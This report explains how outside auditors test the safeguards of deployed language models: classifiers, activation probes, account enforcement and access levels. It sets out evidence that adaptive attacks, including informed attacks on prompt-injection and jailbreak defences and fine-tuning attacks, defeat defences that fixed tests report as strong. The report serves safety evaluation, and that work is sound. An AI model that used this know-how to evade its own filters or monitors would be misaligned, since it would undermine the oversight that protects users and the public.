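# Auditing the safeguards of deployed AI models with full knowledge of the system

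## What the safeguards are and what an auditor can be shown

Companies that sell access to large language models try to keep customers from using them to make weapons, break into computer networks or do other serious harm. They train the model to decline such requests, run filters on what users type and what the model writes, and close the accounts of people who keep asking. Together, these protections are called the safeguard stack. In a safeguard audit, people outside the company test the stack. Some auditors can only send prompts and read the replies, as a customer would. Others receive design documents, the scores that the filters assign, or a version of the model without its protections. In full-knowledge testing, the developer tells the testers how the safeguards work, whether or not it also gives them the model's weights (the billions of numbers set during training).

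Such an audit covers the whole system, not just the model. RUSI (2026), a London defence think tank, defines the model as the trained neural network, with its architecture and weights, and the system as the larger product a developer builds by integrating that network. A well-defended system can contain a model that refuses nothing, and thorough refusal training does not guarantee that a system is well defended.

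An auditor wants to know whether a given kind of user can get a given kind of harmful help from the system, and with how much effort. Someone has to specify the user, the harm and the effort before testing starts, because otherwise nobody can check a claim that the safeguards work. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, makes this the developer's first step. The developer turns a usage rule, such as a ban on cyber attacks, into a requirement that the safeguards must meet, and names the attackers and the assumptions behind it.

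OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) sets out a specific threat model for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT released in July 2025 that browses the web and runs code for its user. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied its stronger safeguards as a precaution. The card describes two kinds of attacker: novices trying to obtain or make a known biological threat, and experts trying to make or modify one. OpenAI expected an attacker to need the model's help repeatedly over weeks or months, so a single bad answer would not count as failure. OpenAI describes its threat model as sensitive to assumptions about attackers' motives, resources and persistence. An auditor who tests only the filters accepts those assumptions without checking them.

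### One request through a real stack

A user who asks ChatGPT agent how to modify a respiratory virus could be a vaccine researcher. To deal with such cases, OpenAI wrote a taxonomy of biological content with three main categories. Weaponization covers help with no likely legitimate use. High-risk dual use covers any substantial help with designing, modifying, growing or deploying a self-replicating agent, including for vaccine work. Low-risk dual use covers general explanations that would not equip anyone to start laboratory work.

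OpenAI trained the model itself to refuse all weaponization requests and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics, so it will probably give our user a general answer.

OpenAI also runs a two-tier filter on all of the product's traffic, including the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final output. The first tier is a fast classifier that only separates biology from everything else. OpenAI set it to catch nearly all biology and accepted that this would cause false alarms. These do little damage because they only send the text on to the second tier. There, a monitor model that reasons before it answers places the text in the taxonomy, which determines whether the user may see it. The monitor should stop any usable protocol that the agent writes despite its training. OpenAI published the error rates of both tiers. The card also describes a flaw in the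 design: a user may briefly glimpse prohibited material in a summary of the agent's reasoning before the system blocks the final answer. OpenAI judged that such glimpses would seldom contain enough detail to be dangerous.

Account enforcement works more slowly. Automated systems and human reviewers, including specialists in biological threats, search conversations for people trying to create a biological threat. OpenAI bans these people, takes measures against those who return under another name, and may notify the police in extreme cases. The company tested the pipeline on two days of traffic from its red-teamers, the people it had asked to attack the product. The pipeline put every tester active in those two days in the queue for high-risk review, and staff banned their accounts. That is encouraging, though people trying hard to break a product are easier to spot than someone who spreads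 a few careful questions over a month.

The last layer is repairing the safeguards after launch. OpenAI expects people to find jailbreaks, which are input strategies that get prohibited output despite the safeguards. It looks for them on social media, in its own traffic and through a bug bounty, which pays outside researchers for reports. A response team then checks that it can reproduce the jailbreak and that the filters missed it, patches the filters, and updates the policy and the tests. Sometimes the team concludes that the model needs retraining.

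OpenAI bases separate claims on this design. One is that users cannot cause severe harm by the routes in the threat model. Another is that if the model does help and the filters miss it, enforcement will catch the user before the harm is done. An auditor can test the first claim by trying to misuse the model. The second is much harder to test that way, because a tester with an ordinary account learns only whether and when OpenAI closes the account.

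### What developers have added since

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers (Sharma et al., 2025) are filters trained on artificial conversations. These conversations are generated from a constitution, a written set of rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the first version, one classifier checked the user's input and another checked the model's output.

That separation turned out to be a weakness. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report attacks in which the question looked harmless to one filter and the answer looked harmless to the other. Their replacement reads the answer together with the question. They also added a cheaper kind of filter, the linear probe, which works on the model's activations: the numbers that each layer of the network produces as it processes text. A probe multiplies each activation by a learned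 weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm:

p = σ(W·ψ + b)

Here ψ stands for the activations at one point in the text, W and b for the values the probe learns in training, and σ for a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In training, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over a run of consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words), so that one odd token would not get a whole reply flagged. In the finished system, the probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier model.

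OpenAI took a similar step a year after ChatGPT agent. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the two larger models of that family, Sol and Terra, have activation classifiers for higher-risk subjects. When a classifier predicts harmful text, the system pauses the reply mid-stream while a separate check looks at the content, then blocks it or lets it continue. OpenAI trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. The smallest model, Luna, has none. GPT-5.6 therefore has at least two different safeguard stacks, and an auditor who examines Sol's will learn little about Luna's.

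Account enforcement has become more graded as well. Short of a ban, OpenAI can put a GPT-5.6 user under extra monitoring, move the account to stricter blocking or invite the user to apply for trusted access, a programme that gives vetted researchers and security staff help that the filters block for everyone else. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra, the company's first model at the highest level of its cybersecurity risk scale, refuses a wider range of requests from accounts the company rates as higher risk, and that monitors use more context for those users. Because the same prompt can now get different treatment depending on who sends it, an auditor has to know the test account's status, and "a stated kind of user" has to cover vetted biologists as well as anonymous customers.

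The AI Security Institute sorts safeguards by function. System safeguards, such as refusal training, classifiers and monitors, prevent someone who already has access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system. Access safeguards, such as bans and vetting, keep dangerous people off the system. Maintenance safeguards, such as bug bounties and rapid repair, keep the other two effective over time. The scheme excludes protection of the weights against theft, which OpenAI counts among its own safeguards as "access control", a term easily confused with the Institute's "access safeguards". Attack prompts test only system safeguards. To test a ban, someone has to try to return after being banned, and to test maintenance, someone has to report a vulnerability and see how long it takes to be fixed.

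### What counts as a successful attack

OpenAI expects severe harm to require many answers from the model, so it worries most about universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work across most or all prohibited requests in a domain. For cyber attacks, it reasons that serious help takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that an attacker who needs a new trick at every turn has to put in increasing effort and gets worse work from the model.

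Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a strategy that consistently gets past the safeguards on a majority of target questions. Their testers had eight such questions, and an answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as many points on a marking scheme as an unprotected model's answer. The paper's headline result, however, is that no attack on the final system drew answers of comparable detail to all eight. An attack that succeeded on six would be universal by the definition but would not contradict the headline result. Anyone who reads "no universal jailbreak found" in an audit needs to know which standard the auditors used.

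An answer that gets past every filter can still be a poor one. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, on hard science questions while using two attacks of the kind that had beaten the older classifiers. The model scored 74.2% without an attack, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Some of the protection in a stack of safeguards therefore comes from attacks making the model perform worse. Cunningham and colleagues do not rely on this, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that people could find others that do less damage.

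### Kinds of access

The usual terms for an auditor's level of access come from software testing, by way of *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs to the model and studies the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as some activations or the probabilities it gives to possible next words. White-box access is full access to the weights, activations and gradients (which show how a small change anywhere in the network or its input would change the output), and it includes the ability to fine-tune the model, that is, to train it further. Outside-the-box access covers everything around the model, including source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the results of the developer's own tests. The paper also describes de facto white-box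 access, in which auditors can run any analysis they like on the model but cannot copy its weights.

They argue that black-box access hides a system's components, so an auditor cannot study an input or output filter separately from the rest. When ChatGPT agent declines a request, the tester may not be able to tell whether the refusal came from the model or a filter. OpenAI trains GPT-5.6's refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two will not fail on the same inputs, but a tester who sees only the final reply has no good way to check whether this worked.

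Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) turned these kinds of access into a scale in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They were responding to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means. Their scale has three levels, which combine three dimensions of access to the model, information about it, and time.

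At Access Level 1 (AL1), evaluators can query the model before release, read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), use a helpful-only version without refusal training, and switch the input and output classifiers on and off. They have at least 20 business days. They also learn the architecture of the filters, the refusal logic and the filters' performance figures, which is fairly generous for a level labelled "minimal information". Charnock and colleagues reason that evaluators need these details because the code requires them to assess whether the protections work, which they could hardly do from a bare list.

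AL2 adds the classifiers' responses to each input and output, the probabilities the model assigns to its words, control over how the system samples those words, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. Evaluators also get a detailed account of how the developer ran its internal tests. AL3 adds access to activations, gradients and the classifiers themselves, along with filter thresholds, safety training data and full internal reports. This access lasts more than 20 business days. Actual evaluations have fallen short, especially in the time allowed. Charnock and colleagues report that the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

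Researchers define the access labels differently. Casper and colleagues classify fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues classify ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box and fine-tuning with a custom training objective as white-box. Charnock and colleagues also classify access to helpful-only models and to models with classifiers switched off as black-box, because the evaluator still only sends and reads text. These two kinds of access make a large difference to an audit of safeguards, so they have their own row here.

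| Access | What an auditor can check about a classifier | What an auditor can check about refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box, product as sold | Whether a request gets through the whole stack | The same; a block may come from either layer |
| Black-box, with protections switched off | How many attacks get through with the classifier on and with it off | What the model refuses unaided, and what a helpful-only version would have answered |
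| Grey-box | The label or score for each attempt, near misses included | How probable a harmful answer was, even where the model refused; whether fine-tuning removes the refusals |
| White-box | The classifier on its own, apart from the model | Whether dangerous knowledge remains beneath the refusals; resistance to attacks on the model's internals |
| Outside-the-box | Thresholds, measured error rates, and whether the policy covers the stated threat | Which topics and which attack prompts the training covered |

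In practice, "full knowledge" has usually meant the bottom row and parts of the second and third. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI showed UK AISI its policy text and the reasoning of its monitors. For GPT-5.6, it gave UK AISI the exact policy wording, the monitor's reasoning and live classifier labels, and called this "extensive grey box access". Charnock and colleagues record that Anthropic and OpenAI have also given British and American government testers details of safeguard architecture, lists of known vulnerabilities and classifier scores. Outsiders have also received unprotected versions. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, used a helpful-only ChatGPT agent to measure what the model could do without its refusals. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues, working from public information, wrote that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access, which includes access to the weights,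 on a closed model.

Auditors gained more access during 2026, mostly of the outside-the-box kind. That summer, the research groups METR and Redwood Research each placed someone inside OpenAI to study how it monitors its own agents. Their "deep" access consisted of code, documentation and conversations with staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI's list for its next round of assessors, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, includes model checkpoints, which are versions saved during training. This may not include access to the weights, since an evaluator can query a checkpoint without seeing them.

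The missing weights matter more for some safeguards than for others. If a monitor reads text and writes out its reasoning, an auditor who sees that reasoning can trace where it went wrong. With an activation classifier, a tester without access to the model's internals sees only the label, not the signals behind it. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's new assessors, may be an exception, because it is to analyse models during training runs with tools for reading their internals. But the stated purpose of this work is debugging and alignment, and ITPro describes OpenAI's own researchers as its main audience.

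## The reasoning for and against testing with inside knowledge

A developer that shows outsiders its policy wording and classifier labels gives up secrets that might have slowed an attacker down. The usual argument for sharing them comes from cryptography, where designers have long assumed that attackers know how their systems work.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In the nineteenth century the telegraph made armies depend on ciphers in the field, where the enemy could capture a codebook. Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six rules for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883). The second, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the method must not need secrecy ("n'exige pas le secret") and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The third is that the correspondents must be able to change the key, the short secret setting used with the method, whenever they like.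 The mathematician Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), shortened the principle to "the enemy knows the system".

A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10²⁶. A spy who steals a description of the method still has to find the key, and if he steals the key too, the army can pick a new one the same day. A large number of keys is not enough for security, since about fifty letters of intercepted English usually leave only one solution to this cipher. Cryptographers therefore also want grounds for believing that nobody can work out the key. They have proved that no amount of computing can break the one-time pad, which uses a fresh random key as long as the message. For most ciphers in use, they only assume that breaking them takes more computation than anyone can do.

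*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies the principle to machine learning. An evaluator should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each query meet both conditions, but a fixed set added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the output the model should have produced from the one it returned.

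A safeguard classifier has no secret that is both hard to discover and easy to replace. Its developer can change the blocking threshold in a moment, but an attacker can learn roughly where the threshold lies by seeing which prompts pass. The weights are harder to extract, but an attacker only needs a prompt that gets through, and can find one by trying prompts on the product. Retraining the classifier costs far more than choosing a new key, and the old attack may still work afterwards. Kerckhoffs's clause about replacing the key is therefore the hard one for classifiers to satisfy, and *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, the preface to a reprint of his 1883 articles, says that people often forget it.

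Classifiers also lack general proofs of robustness. Carlini and colleagues explain that existing proofs for neural networks generally cover only small changes to a specific set of inputs and give no assurance about any others. These proofs often take too much computation even for networks of modest size. Attackers who work with text also aren't limited to small changes. Someone disguising malware can alter the program as much as they like as long as it still does its damage, and someone can reword a prohibited request just as freely. Once an attacker knows everything about a classifier, its only remaining protection is the difficulty of fooling it, which for now people can only estimate by trying.

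### How researchers came to require adaptive attacks

Researchers learned how misleading such attempts can be while studying adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. In a common test, the attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 8 brightness steps out of 256, which a person would hardly notice. A defence's score is the classifier's accuracy on the altered images. An attacker who has the weights can follow the gradient, step by step, towards an image that the classifier mislabels.

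*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access but offered no mathematical proof. Seven of them owed their scores to gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless. Attacks that followed the gradient got stuck, although images that fooled the classifier still existed. Attacks that worked around the damaged gradients broke six of the seven completely and the other in part. The two defences that held up, with modest scores of 47% and 15%, both used adversarial training, which means training the classifier on adversarial examples until it labels them correctly.

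Carlini and colleagues turned this experience into a guide for evaluators. Above all, they call for adaptive attacks, which the evaluator designs for a particular defence after studying it. Running existing attacks with their default settings isn't enough, because their inventors tuned them against earlier defences. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for testing only against an attacker who is unaware of the defence. They also provide a long checklist, but warn that a useless defence could pass every item.

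Researchers proposing new defences took up the demand quickly. The share who tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then tested thirteen of the newer defences, chosen from leading conferences. For each one, they read the paper and code, wrote down guesses about where the defence might fail, and built an attack based on those guesses. All thirteen defences were less robust than originally reported. The table gives results from both studies.

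| Defence | Re-tested by | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transforming the image before classifying it | Athalye and colleagues | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Athalye and colleagues | 32.8% | 0% |
| Coarser encoding of pixels, with adversarial training | Athalye and colleagues | 80% | 30% |
| Keeping only the strongest signals in each layer, with adversarial training | Tramèr and colleagues | 50.0% | 0.16% |
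| Deleting and reconstructing pixels, with adversarial training | Tramèr and colleagues | 50% | 32% |
| One adversarially trained detector per class | Tramèr and colleagues | 55% | 37% |

The four defences in the table that build on adversarial training were all less robust than ordinary adversarial training alone. The added parts had made them worse, and the original tests had been too weak to show it. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques for their attacks, most of which were simpler than the ones the defences' creators had tried, but they did have to think about each defence separately. Other researchers had run an automated attack tool on four of the same defences, and it only partly succeeded against two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. Tramèr and colleagues propose an informal theorem that for any attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. A defence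 that survives a standard set of attacks may therefore be weak and just happen to stop those attacks.

These results don't provide a failure rate for commercial safeguards. The defences were academic prototypes for classifying images, and Tramèr and colleagues chose theirs for variety rather than at random, though they reported every one they chose. Researchers have since run similar experiments on defences for language models. The older work is still relevant to audits because the inventors of these defences were the first to test them. They had the weights, the code and complete knowledge of the design, but they still missed attacks that other people found. Full knowledge helps a tester who is good at attacking and wants to succeed, but it may not help other testers much.

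### Refuting a claim and confirming it

Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one way through, while a defender has to show that there is none. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" for the same reason. Suppose a developer claims that no novice can get a usable weapons protocol from its product. If a tester gets one by means that a novice has, the claim is false, however many other attempts failed. An attack that uses other means may still be important, but it doesn't refute this claim. Claims about rates are harder to refute. A single success is compatible with "fewer than 1% of attempts succeed", unless the same trick keeps working when repeated.

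A failed search is evidence only to the extent that the searchers would have found something had it been there. Imagine an auditor who starts out thinking it equally likely that a universal jailbreak exists and that none does. Let d be the chance that the red team would find one if it existed. After the team comes back empty-handed, the probability that none exists is

P = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − d)) = 1 / (2 − d)

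The auditor's confidence rises from 50% to 56% if d is 0.2, and to 91% if d is 0.9. Both teams would report the same result, that they found no universal jailbreak.

The argument for inside knowledge is that it raises d for a given amount of skill and time. Carlini and colleagues report that in the 2018 study, re-implementing the defences took five times as long as attacking them. Testers who receive working code can spend that time on attacks.

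Nobody knows the value of d for a real team, but an auditor can get evidence about it. The 2019 guide suggests trying any new attack on defences already known to be broken, and on models with a deliberate flaw. An auditor could similarly ask the developer to leave a known hole in a test copy of the stack. If the red team misses the hole, its failure to break the real stack is only weak evidence that the stack is secure.

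### What a thousand clean trials can show

Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts and none succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each has the same probability p of success, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

If the true rate were above 0.3%, then, a clean run would occur less than one time in twenty. (For large numbers of trials, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.) A rate of 0.3% would still allow about 30,000 successes in 10 million attempts. To lower the bound to one expected success in 10 million attempts, the testers would need about 30 million clean trials.

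Even the 0.3% bound holds only if the attempts are independent. A thousand prompts that reword ten basic ideas may provide little more evidence than ten trials, and the same formula gives a bound of 26% for ten clean trials.

The bound also assumes that later attempts resemble the tests, but attackers have a strong incentive to try something different. If all possible prompts are sorted into styles, with wᵢ the share of test prompts in style i and sᵢ the success rate of that style, random testing bounds the average, Σ wᵢsᵢ. A style that makes up one in a million test prompts and works every time adds only 0.0001 percentage points to this average, and a random sample of 1,000 prompts has only about a 0.1% chance of including it. An attacker who discovers this style will use only that style and succeed every time. The attacker's success rate is then the largest sᵢ, and a bound on the average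 puts no useful limit on it. If the attacker posts the trick online, everyone who reads the post can achieve the same success rate.

Carlini and colleagues give a more extreme example, a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but someone deliberately searching for it might find it quickly. More generally, Casper and colleagues state that without further assumptions, no finite number of queries to a black box guarantees anything about untried inputs.

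Random trials are still useful for estimating how often ordinary users encounter prohibited material by accident, if the prompts come from ordinary traffic. For deliberate misuse, readers of an audit learn more from how the testers chose their attempts, and what they knew at the time, than from how many attempts they made.

### When an insider's failure tells us about outsiders

A defence that withstands attackers with full access also withstands attackers who can only send queries, as Carlini and colleagues note, while the reverse doesn't follow. People with the weights and design documents can do everything a customer can do and more, so the best attack available to them is at least as good as the best one available to customers:

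best attack by outsiders ≤ best possible attack by insiders

However, an audit measures the best attack that the team found, which may be much weaker than the best possible one. Unless the team came close to the best attack that inside access allows, its failure does not rule out a successful attack by outsiders.

One defence in the 2018 study shows how the inference can fail. The paper proposing it reported 80% accuracy against a full-access attack, but only 67% against adversarial examples made on a different model, which needed no access to the defended one. Athalye and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when an attack with less access does more damage, because it suggests the full-access attack is not working properly. Their own attack brought accuracy down to 30%. The equivalent in auditing would be a full-knowledge team that finds nothing in a product for which ordinary users are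 already sharing jailbreaks.

A team can also find signs that its attack is close to the strongest possible. For the defence in the last row of the table, Tramèr and colleagues doubt that anyone could push accuracy much below 37%, because the defence is simple, the attack is simple enough to leave little room for mistakes, and more steps and restarts lowered accuracy by only one further percentage point. They add that without a proof, such a judgement will always be empirical.

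Another difficulty with testing deployed systems is that insiders often can't do everything outsiders can. A team with excellent documents but only a week to work has less time than the public will have over the following year. Testers who can only type text into a single account will miss any attack that needs uploaded files, connected tools or several accounts, all of which customers might use, however much the testers know about the classifiers. A full-knowledge result is most informative about outsiders when the team could also use the finished product as customers do, attacked it for as long as a determined outsider would, and got diminishing returns towards the end.

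### Three objections

Some security professionals think Kerckhoffs's principle is too revered. A contributor to Financial Cryptography (2004), a website on the subject, wrote that many systems do provide security through obscurity. A jailbreaker who has to guess how a filter works will waste attempts on the wrong layer, and on a product with account enforcement, each wasted attempt is another chance to get caught. Athalye and colleagues concede that one of the defences they broke might be stronger against an attacker who didn't know exactly how it transformed the image.

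Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should assume that the enemy knows the method, but they can still keep it secret, as governments often do with the ciphers that protect classified material. Secrecy becomes a problem when a developer counts it as protection without knowing how long it will last. Employees change jobs, and users compare notes. An auditor who knows the secret can test what protection is left once it gets out, and a second team without it can show how long the secret delays an attacker. Here the image researchers' standards may be too strict for deployed products. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is no more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one, which is right when the attacker has a copy of the model on their own computer. On a live service that watches for repeated attempts, delay can be a useful protection, provided the developer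 can say how much effort it adds and how that changes the risk.

Another objection is that full-knowledge tests exaggerate the danger, because real attackers have neither the weights nor the policy text. The strength of this objection depends on what the successful attack needed. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who developed them on open models and then transferred them, without needing the closed models' weights. But attacks often fail to transfer. In the image research, Tramèr and colleagues found that even the best transferred attacks typically succeed less than half the time and require a very similar source model. An attack that depends on the exact weights of a developer's private classifier may be out of reach for everyone outside the company unless someone steals the weights. An auditor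 who finds such an attack should try it through the ordinary product before calling it a risk from customers. If the auditor's only inside knowledge was the policy wording, and the resulting prompt works on the public site, the objection is much weaker, since a customer could find the same prompt by luck or persistence.

Finally, whatever a developer shows an auditor can leak. Casper and colleagues answer this mostly with precedents from other industries. The International Atomic Energy Agency has over 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, who visit nuclear facilities. Financial auditors work under confidentiality clauses and rules against conflicts of interest. An AI developer could likewise have auditors work on its premises, or it could give them a mock model to build tests with and then run those tests on the real model itself. Casper and colleagues also argue that staff may be a bigger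 source of leaks, since AI companies regularly hire from one another. They acknowledge some open problems, including that certain measurements of a model's internals would let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

Those remedies mainly protect weights and trade secrets. A safeguard audit also produces a list of working attacks, which could itself be stolen. Tramèr and colleagues told the researchers who built all thirteen defences about their attacks before publishing, and said they knew of no deployed system that relied on those defences. Auditors of a product with millions of users can give the same warning, but the attacks will keep working until the developer fixes the safeguards. A badly set threshold may take minutes to correct. If the classifier has to learn a kind of request it has never recognised, the developer needs new training data and a new round of tests, and the auditors have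 to keep their findings secret in the meantime.

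## Controlled experiments on what more access reveals

If inside knowledge helps, testers who have it should find flaws that other testers miss in the same system. Researchers can check this by keeping the system fixed and varying what the testers know or what they can do to it. Few experiments do this cleanly. In some, the better-informed testers also have stronger attack methods, and many look for flaws unrelated to misuse.

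### Fixed and adaptive attacks on the same defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested twelve published defences for language models. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Papers on defences typically test them with a fixed list of known attack prompts, or with a general-purpose attack program given little computing time. Nasr and colleagues instead chose a method they expected to work against each defence, and most of their success rates were above 90%.

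Two of the defences target jailbreaks. RPO adds an optimised passage to the prompt, and Circuit Breakers trains the model so that harmful requests disrupt its internal processing. On a standard set of harmful requests, the attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. The other ten defences target prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads while working for an innocent user. Those results are less direct evidence about misuse safeguards, where the user is the attacker, but four of the ten defences are filters, which developers also use against misuse.

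Nasr and colleagues tested seven of the injection defences with a fixed attack and an adaptive one on the same kinds of agent task. The fixed attack was a standard template. The adaptive attack was an automated search in which a language model revised its attempts based on the results of earlier ones, using up to 800 queries per task. The table gives the success rates on two underlying models.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
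|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks off trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (compares two runs) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

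The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence in place, so a developer who used it to test a new defence on that model would get a perfect score even if the defence did nothing. The adaptive search did reveal differences between the defences. On GPT-5 Mini, PromptGuard did not change the search's success rate, while Spotlighting and PIGuard lowered it from 75% to just under 50%. PIGuard also reduced the agent's score for useful work from 72% to 54%.

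The two kinds of test differed in more than the attacker's knowledge. The adaptive search had hundreds of attempts, and against the filters it also received their confidence scores, a form of grey-box access. For the two jailbreak defences and some others, the attacking model could read the methods section of the paper that introduced the defence. Nasr and colleagues set no realistic limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it took. An auditor therefore can't use their figures to estimate how long a novice would need.

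The test of MELON comes closest to isolating the effect of knowledge. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same actions, they probably came from planted instructions. The design relies on attackers not knowing about the dummy task. With Llama 3.3 70B as the underlying model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence. When Nasr and colleagues gave it full details of the paper and the implementation, it succeeded 95% of the time. An auditor without the design documents would have concluded that MELON stopped about a quarter of attacks, but it stopped only about a twentieth of those by an informed attacker. The difference is about 15 of the 80 tasks in the test set, which is unlikely to be luck. But the result comes from one defence on one model, and disclosure probably hurts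 a defence that depends on a secret more than an ordinary filter.

Nasr and colleagues also held a public competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Nobody told the participants that defences might be in place, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it ran. On each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. Only one of the three participants who tried all 29 scenarios beat the search, succeeding on 75%. Hundreds of uninformed people can find attacks that a well-equipped program misses, which is a reason for caution when a small expert team finds nothing.

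The competition also hints at how much secrecy helps. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. These rates are hard to interpret because participants earned more for shorter attacks, so many resubmitted attacks that already worked, which inflated the rates by different amounts in different challenges. On another model, the success rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8% with PromptGuard switched on, though the filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers.

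### Changing the model instead of the prompt

A tester who has the weights can tamper with the model by altering its weights or activations. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compare this to how engineers design buildings for loads well beyond normal use. Tampering might indicate what a prompt better than any tried so far could achieve.

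Che and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that correctly answered 70% of a set of multiple-choice questions on dual-use biology. They applied eight methods of unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, and saved eight versions of the model from each. Adding one published model brought the total to 65. They then tried five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering on every version. The tampering included small changes to the activations, deleting some of the weights, and brief fine-tuning.

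Representation rerouting, the technique behind Circuit Breakers, best removed the biology knowledge while keeping the model useful. It brought the score down to 26%, about the same as guessing. The best prompt attack raised the score only to 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. A tester limited to those prompt attacks would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. For six of the eight methods, a single step of fine-tuning restored more than 25 percentage points.

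To see how such a test could bound what prompts might reach, let I be the largest rise in the score that any prompt attack could cause, and let T be the rise after fine-tuning. An auditor wants to know I, but each prompt attack gives only a figure that is no larger than I. Suppose that

I ≤ T

for every model. A low T would then show that no prompt could recover much. No theorem guarantees this. Someone free to make any change at all to the weights could do at least as well as any prompt, but a few steps of fine-tuning are just one such change. Che and colleagues therefore checked the inequality by experiment, using the five prompt attacks as stand-ins for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

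On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt attack. Co-authors from UK AISI then contributed a private attack that the other authors could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. The private attack is the more realistic test, since auditors worry about attacks they don't know. These counts are weaker evidence than they look, because nearly all the models are successive versions from the same eight training runs, and all of them derive from one small model.

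Che and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning did better than the prompt attacks on those eight, but not on the ninth, which its creators had trained to comply with everything. Similarly, on the biology questions, the best prompt raised the original model's score to 75%, while the best tampering raised it only to 71%. In both cases the model had little suppressed ability for fine-tuning to release, so T is weak evidence about I.

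A more serious failure for auditors was that fine-tuning didn't generally outdo Cascade, a private attack by the company Haize Labs that works over several turns of conversation. Models that were weak against one did tend to be weak against the other. The tampering tests used single questions, while developers such as OpenAI expect people seeking serious help with misuse to need many turns. To bound such misuse, an auditor would at least have to test the fine-tuned model in long conversations too.

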